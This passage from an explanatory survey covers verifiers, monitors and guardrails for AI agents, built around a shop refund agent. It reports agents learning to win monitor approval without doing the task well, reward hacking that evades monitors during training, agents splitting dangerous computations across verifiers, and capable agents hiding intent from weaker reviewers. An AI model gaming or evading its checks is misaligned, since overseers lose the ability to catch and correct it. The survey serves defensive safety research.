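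With the rules, GPT-4o-mini's success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The agents also became more consistent. GPT-4o-mini solved 8% of tasks in all five attempts without the rules and 26% with them.

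The four rules varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the correct solution to its task. The rule on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the rule on baggage blocked 42, only 2 of them correctly. An overall success rate would not have revealed the bad rule. On one task, the agent kept running into a block and failed all five attempts. In a retail test where the tools already rejected forbidden requests, the extra rules brought no gain. On eight tasks selected for this type of failure, the gain was 30 points, more than twice the gain on the full set. The researchers wrote the rules and tested them on the same tasks, so the benefit might be smaller on new tasks.

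*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a way to continue after a denial. The agent writes a plan before it acts, and an automated prover checks whether any path through the plan could break a rule. If the plan cancels a booking without first checking that no flight has been flown, the prover rejects it and the agent revises it. The prover can also require later steps, such as the message that must follow a refund under R4. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent then looks in the plan for another way to proceed.

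The results for Claude Opus 4.6 on τ²-bench show the difference between blocking and guiding:

| Check | Airline: finished | Airline: finished without a violation | Retail: finished | Retail: finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Model as judge (NeMo Guardrails) | 70.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 38.6% |
| Rule monitor (AgentSpec) | 62.0% | 56.0% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
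| Rule monitor (Agent Behavioral Contracts) | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 29.8% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

A strong agent finishes far more tasks safely than the small models in Sah and colleagues' study, even without a check. But in retail, it finished fewer tasks, and fewer safely, with each of the three ordinary checks, so a capable model doesn't remove the problem. With a verified plan, the same model finished most tasks in both the airline and retail domains. The average cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80 in airline and from $0.37 to $0.64 in retail.

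How much of the gain comes from the plan varies by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's safe success rose from 34% without a check to 50% with a verified plan but no monitor, and to 60% with both. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 28%, 38% and 62%, so the monitor added more than the plan did. Soteria's record of zero violations is weak evidence of safety, because He and colleagues used their own formal rules both to block actions and to count violations, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and documents, Soteria finished 18.6% of tasks with Opus 4.6. The unchecked agent finished 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation.

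A check can reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes by wrongly blocking safe ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports tests on agents that carry out physical instructions. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. A guardrail that wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe tasks lowered this to 59.2%, and one that wrongly stopped 26.8% lowered it to 45.2%.

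Correct restrictions can also make an agent's work harder. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 current coding agents on 89 tasks in a sandbox that limited their network access, file changes and privileges. The sandbox had no verifier, and the agents received ordinary system errors with no explanation. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost rose by 16% to 167%. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks examined more closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds.

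Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the restrictions because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. Anyone testing a check on whole tasks should therefore first confirm that each task has a permitted solution. If the shop's test includes a customer who wants a second refund on order 5512, the correct result is a polite refusal, and a scoring program that requires a payment would record the verifier's success as a failure.

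## Limits that better verifiers do not remove

Even if the shop's verifier made no mistakes on any test set, refunds could still go wrong. A verifier checks only the conditions someone has given it, and no program can check every condition the shop might want to set for an agent's code.

### Rice's theorem

To judge a single refund, the verifier compares a few values. When the agent proposes a script, the shop may want to know whether it will ever pay twice for one order. No program can answer such questions correctly for every script. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "refund".

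No verifier can tell for every script whether it will make the double payment. Let $q$ be any program that only calculates, and consider the script "run $q$, then refund order 5512 twice". This script breaks R3 exactly when $q$ finishes. A verifier that judged all such scripts correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

No method can prove the safety of every safe program, although watching a program can prove that it breaks a prohibition. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program tries the even numbers in turn and performs a forbidden action only if it finds a counterexample, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle tested the program up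 to 2,000,004 without a violation, but that doesn't settle what happens at the next number.

A time limit makes the question answerable, since the verifier can run the script in a sandbox until the limit, but this can take as long as running the script itself. Pérez-Acle constructs a script that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Any verdict on this script that arrives well before the limit is wrong, so a verifier that is always right must sometimes run for about the whole limit.

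Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, find a similar obstacle for whole agents with limited memory. Suppose an agent's context holds $L$ entries, each with $B+1$ possible values. A verifier that can only query the agent must, in the worst case, try at least

$$(B+1)^L + L - 1$$

contexts. With ten entries of ten possible values each, that is more than ten billion.

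Worst cases may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. But random programs are a poor substitute for the scripts that agents write, and an attacker who can influence an agent's code may deliberately delay the violation.

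### Restricting what the agent can request

Designers can avoid Rice's theorem by having the verifier judge requests instead of programs. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language from the company Mashin whose programs can calculate anything but can't directly affect the outside world. To act, a program must issue an *intent*, a finite record of the action, its target and its parameters. A separate interpreter allows the intent, denies it or refers it to someone else. The interpreter can check whether a refund request is for at most $200 with a simple comparison, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stay within its refund limit.

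The shop does the same when it checks the script's refunds to 40 kettle buyers one at a time. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the gate changes what happens instead of predicting it. But the shop still can't always know in advance whether a script will finish. Here the daily limit stops the script partway, and 15 customers have to wait for their refunds.

The restriction also has to cover every route to the outside world, and McCann says most existing languages don't ensure this. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools fails once it includes an interpreter such as Python, because the agent can request the approved tool and supply a dangerous program as its input.

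Another approach is to refuse any program that the verifier can't prove safe. Let $O$ be the set of programs that the verifier must admit and $P$ the set of all permitted ones. Pérez-Acle shows that the verifier needs only a checkable set $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The Linux kernel can run small extensions called eBPF programs. Its verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

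A crude set $A$ can exclude a large share of safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a set that admits only programs with no forbidden instruction anywhere, even in parts that never run. It admitted 71.9% of the safe programs in a complete collection of tiny model programs with three states, and 47.3% in one with five states. A more refined set would admit more of the safe programs in models this small, so these rejections are due more to the simplicity of the rule than to undecidability.

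*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. One of its examples of a narrow task is keeping an agent to a list of approved actions.

### Harm that no rule mentions

These theorems assume that someone has already defined what is forbidden. Franco and Gershenson state this assumption and regard defining danger as more of an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one.

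Suppose the agent refunds $80 for the cracked kettle and then writes, as R4 requires, "We've refunded your order, and you're welcome to keep the kettle." The refund complies with R1 to R3 and the message with R4, so every verdict is correct. But water could leak through the crack into the electrical parts, so the shop has encouraged a customer to keep a dangerous appliance. A more accurate verifier wouldn't help, because none of the rules covers product safety.

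Sometimes a rule exists, but the facts needed to apply it are not visible. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts such violations into eight categories, assuming that both the user and the agent act in good faith. In one category, an employee asks an agent to share a folder that contains a restricted document. In another, the agent contacts someone whose engagement with the company has expired. The verifier can catch these violations by looking up each document's restrictions and each contact's status, but someone first has to realise that those facts matter.

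To guard against missing rules, the shop could allow only approved message templates. This would block the sentence about keeping the kettle, unless a template included it, but it would also block many useful replies. A reviewer model with a broad instruction to prevent harm might detect the danger, or it might approve the message because the offer seems generous. The shop can add a rule after each incident, but by then the first customer has already been exposed to the harm.

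### Permitted steps that add up

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A verifier that sees only the current purchase can't distinguish the third request from the first, so making it more accurate can't help.

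A running total solves this case, as the shop's daily limit does for refunds, but only if the verifier checks the final total. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer requires a manager's review when a customer's past losses exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the check passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but nobody repeats the check, and the insurer issues a quote automatically. Repeating the check just before the quote goes out would catch this.

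A total can also be misleading because earlier steps have changed what it counts. Suppose the insurer's policy requires escalation for three or more exceptions, meaning doubtful points in an application:

| Step | Exceptions remaining |
|---|---|
| An agent flags four exceptions | 4 |
| A component decides that two addresses are the same property | 3 |
| A component removes a loss as a duplicate | 2 |
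| A component judges a difference in floor area immaterial | 1 |

The final check counts one exception and doesn't escalate the application. Every component stays within its authority, but together they make a decision that none of them has the authority to make. Kurady and colleagues recommend recounting from the original evidence, using the policy's own definitions. But some reductions correct errors, such as removing one of two identical records. Kurady and colleagues object only to reductions that involve a choice between reasonable interpretations, so someone has to decide which reductions those are.

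The verifier may also lack part of the history, and Hossain and colleagues specify the result "unknown" for such cases.

The problem is harder when different agents take the steps. Franco and Gershenson show that two agents can divide a dangerous computation so that neither half is dangerous on its own. If each agent has its own verifier, both halves pass, even if each verifier could perfectly recognise the complete computation. A single verifier with access to both agents' records could detect the combination, but agents from different companies may not share one.

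*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) leaves open how a subagent's violations should count towards the main agent's total, and which tasks to stop when a shared allowance runs out. At the shop, the first claim to take the total over the $2,000 limit may be valid, but that customer would lose out.

These remedies work only for totals that someone has thought to track. The shop's limit doesn't include vouchers or free replacements. It also allows the agent to pay $1,900 in mistaken refunds every day, or $57,000 in 30 days.

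### When the agent knows more than the verifier

Suppose a coding agent rewrites the shop's payment software. An employee or a weaker model checking the change may understand each line but not how the whole design works, and so miss a serious fault. This gap in understanding can widen when the agent is more capable.

The verifier can still be useful, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that a network rule can block access to the internet without any understanding of the agent's plan. *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, applies the same idea to programs. Their original example was a packet filter, a small program that an application gives to the operating system's kernel to select network traffic. A faulty filter could damage the whole system, because it runs with the kernel's privileges.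 The check works as follows:

1. The kernel's designers set a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a filter may change.
2. The filter's author supplies the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks that the proof is valid and applies to this code and this policy.
4. The kernel runs the filter if the check succeeds and rejects it otherwise.

Checking the proof is mechanical, even if finding it takes great skill. The kernel's check therefore doesn't depend on whether the author is trustworthy or how the author found the proof.

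The shop could ask its agent for similar evidence, though not a full proof. If the agent claims that 40 customers received kettles from a faulty batch, it can attach the batch record for each order. The verifier can quickly confirm all 40, even if the agent had to search through many suppliers' emails to find them. The verifier would find it harder to confirm that the agent hasn't left out a 41st customer, because it would have to examine every other order.

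This approach helps only with claims that someone can state precisely and support with checkable evidence. Lu cautions that for some safety properties, checking is no easier than solving. There is no formal proof that a refund is fair, and a persuasive explanation from the agent is no substitute for one. Requiring proofs also blocks some safe programs. For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the checker's own code, that the checker can't certify.

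An agent may also use its greater ability against the verifier. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review should not be treated as protection against a model that hides its intent.

### Learning what passes

An agent that encounters the same verifier many times may get better at obtaining approval without getting better at its task. This is a particular risk when developers include the verifier's verdict in the agent's training reward. *hacktrace* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect.

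Suppose a verifier misses 10% of bad refunds. If its errors are random, every bad refund has a one in ten chance of passing, and the agent can't learn to improve those odds. If it instead always misses one kind of bad refund and catches all the others, an agent rewarded for approvals may learn to propose only that kind. The miss rate then rises to 100%, although the verifier hasn't changed. A test before training would measure a 10% miss rate in both cases.

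Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Monitors with random errors did better than realistic ones of similar accuracy. Stronger intervention could suppress the unwanted behaviour but was more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. The experiments used one small model, so the effects may differ in larger ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that a coding agent's pass rate can stay high while the share of tasks it solves properly falls.

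Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the deployed verifier out of training and remeasuring its errors whenever the agent changes. Better monitors also help, and in some of Wong and colleagues' tests they kept the unwanted behaviour from rising above its level before training.

Retries create a weaker version of the same pressure without any training. Suppose half of an agent's proposals for a difficult type of task are bad, and the verifier misses 10% of the bad ones but never blocks a good one. With a single attempt, 5% of tasks end in a bad action. If the agent keeps making new, independent proposals until one passes, the share becomes

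$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9.1\%.$$

If no good proposal exists, every task eventually ends in a bad action unless a limit on retries stops the agent first.

For safety tests, Lu recommends monitoring that never returns its findings to the agent, so the agent can't use them to adjust its behaviour. A gate can't fully withhold its findings, because the agent learns from a denial that its action failed. People can also add to the pressure to pass the check. If the shop rewrites its agent's instructions every week to reduce denials, the agent may get better at passing the check but no better at handling refunds.

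### Checking the verifier

The shop also has to check its verifier, and whatever checks the verifier may need checking too. A more capable verifier doesn't end this regress. Franco and Gershenson prove that any program that predicts whether agents are safe is wrong about at least one agent.

The regress can stop at a component simple enough for people to examine thoroughly, as Anderson required of the reference monitor. With proof-carrying code, the kernel relies on a proof checker, which can be much simpler than the software that finds the proofs. A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of components its security depends on, and security engineers try to keep it small. The shop's five lines of Datalog are easy to inspect, but the shop also depends on the software that runs them and on the databases that supply the facts. A reviewer model can't meet Anderson's requirement, so the shop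 has to rely on testing.

Lu describes an independent verifier that tests whether a safety control works. After a shutdown, for example, it checks whether any programs are still running instead of relying on the shutdown controller's report. The shop could send a second refund for a test order through the normal route, then check with the payment service whether any money moved. This tests the routing, the verdict and the enforcement point together. Lu stresses that a successful test shows only that the control works under the conditions tested, and that a relevant configuration change requires a new test.

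Developers who prove theorems about a verifier also need to test whether the running software matches its specification. McCann used a proof assistant to verify 454 theorems about the intent-driven system, then compared the implementation with its specification on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no disagreements. If the inputs were independent, Wilson's formula puts the upper limit for the disagreement rate on similar inputs at about 0.006%. That limit doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an attacker, because they wouldn't be random.

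The verifier's own alarms don't show whether it works. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports the same low reading in training runs with little cheating and in runs with almost nothing but cheating. A month without denials at the shop could mean that the agent behaved well or that the verifier missed every bad refund, so the shop's tests need independently labelled refunds.

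Outsiders can rarely tell whether such independent checks exist. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly explained how software controls the agent's tool calls, but only 4 gave clear evidence that validation was independent of the agent. Companies may carry out checks they don't publish, so these figures measure public disclosure, not how often anyone tests a verifier.
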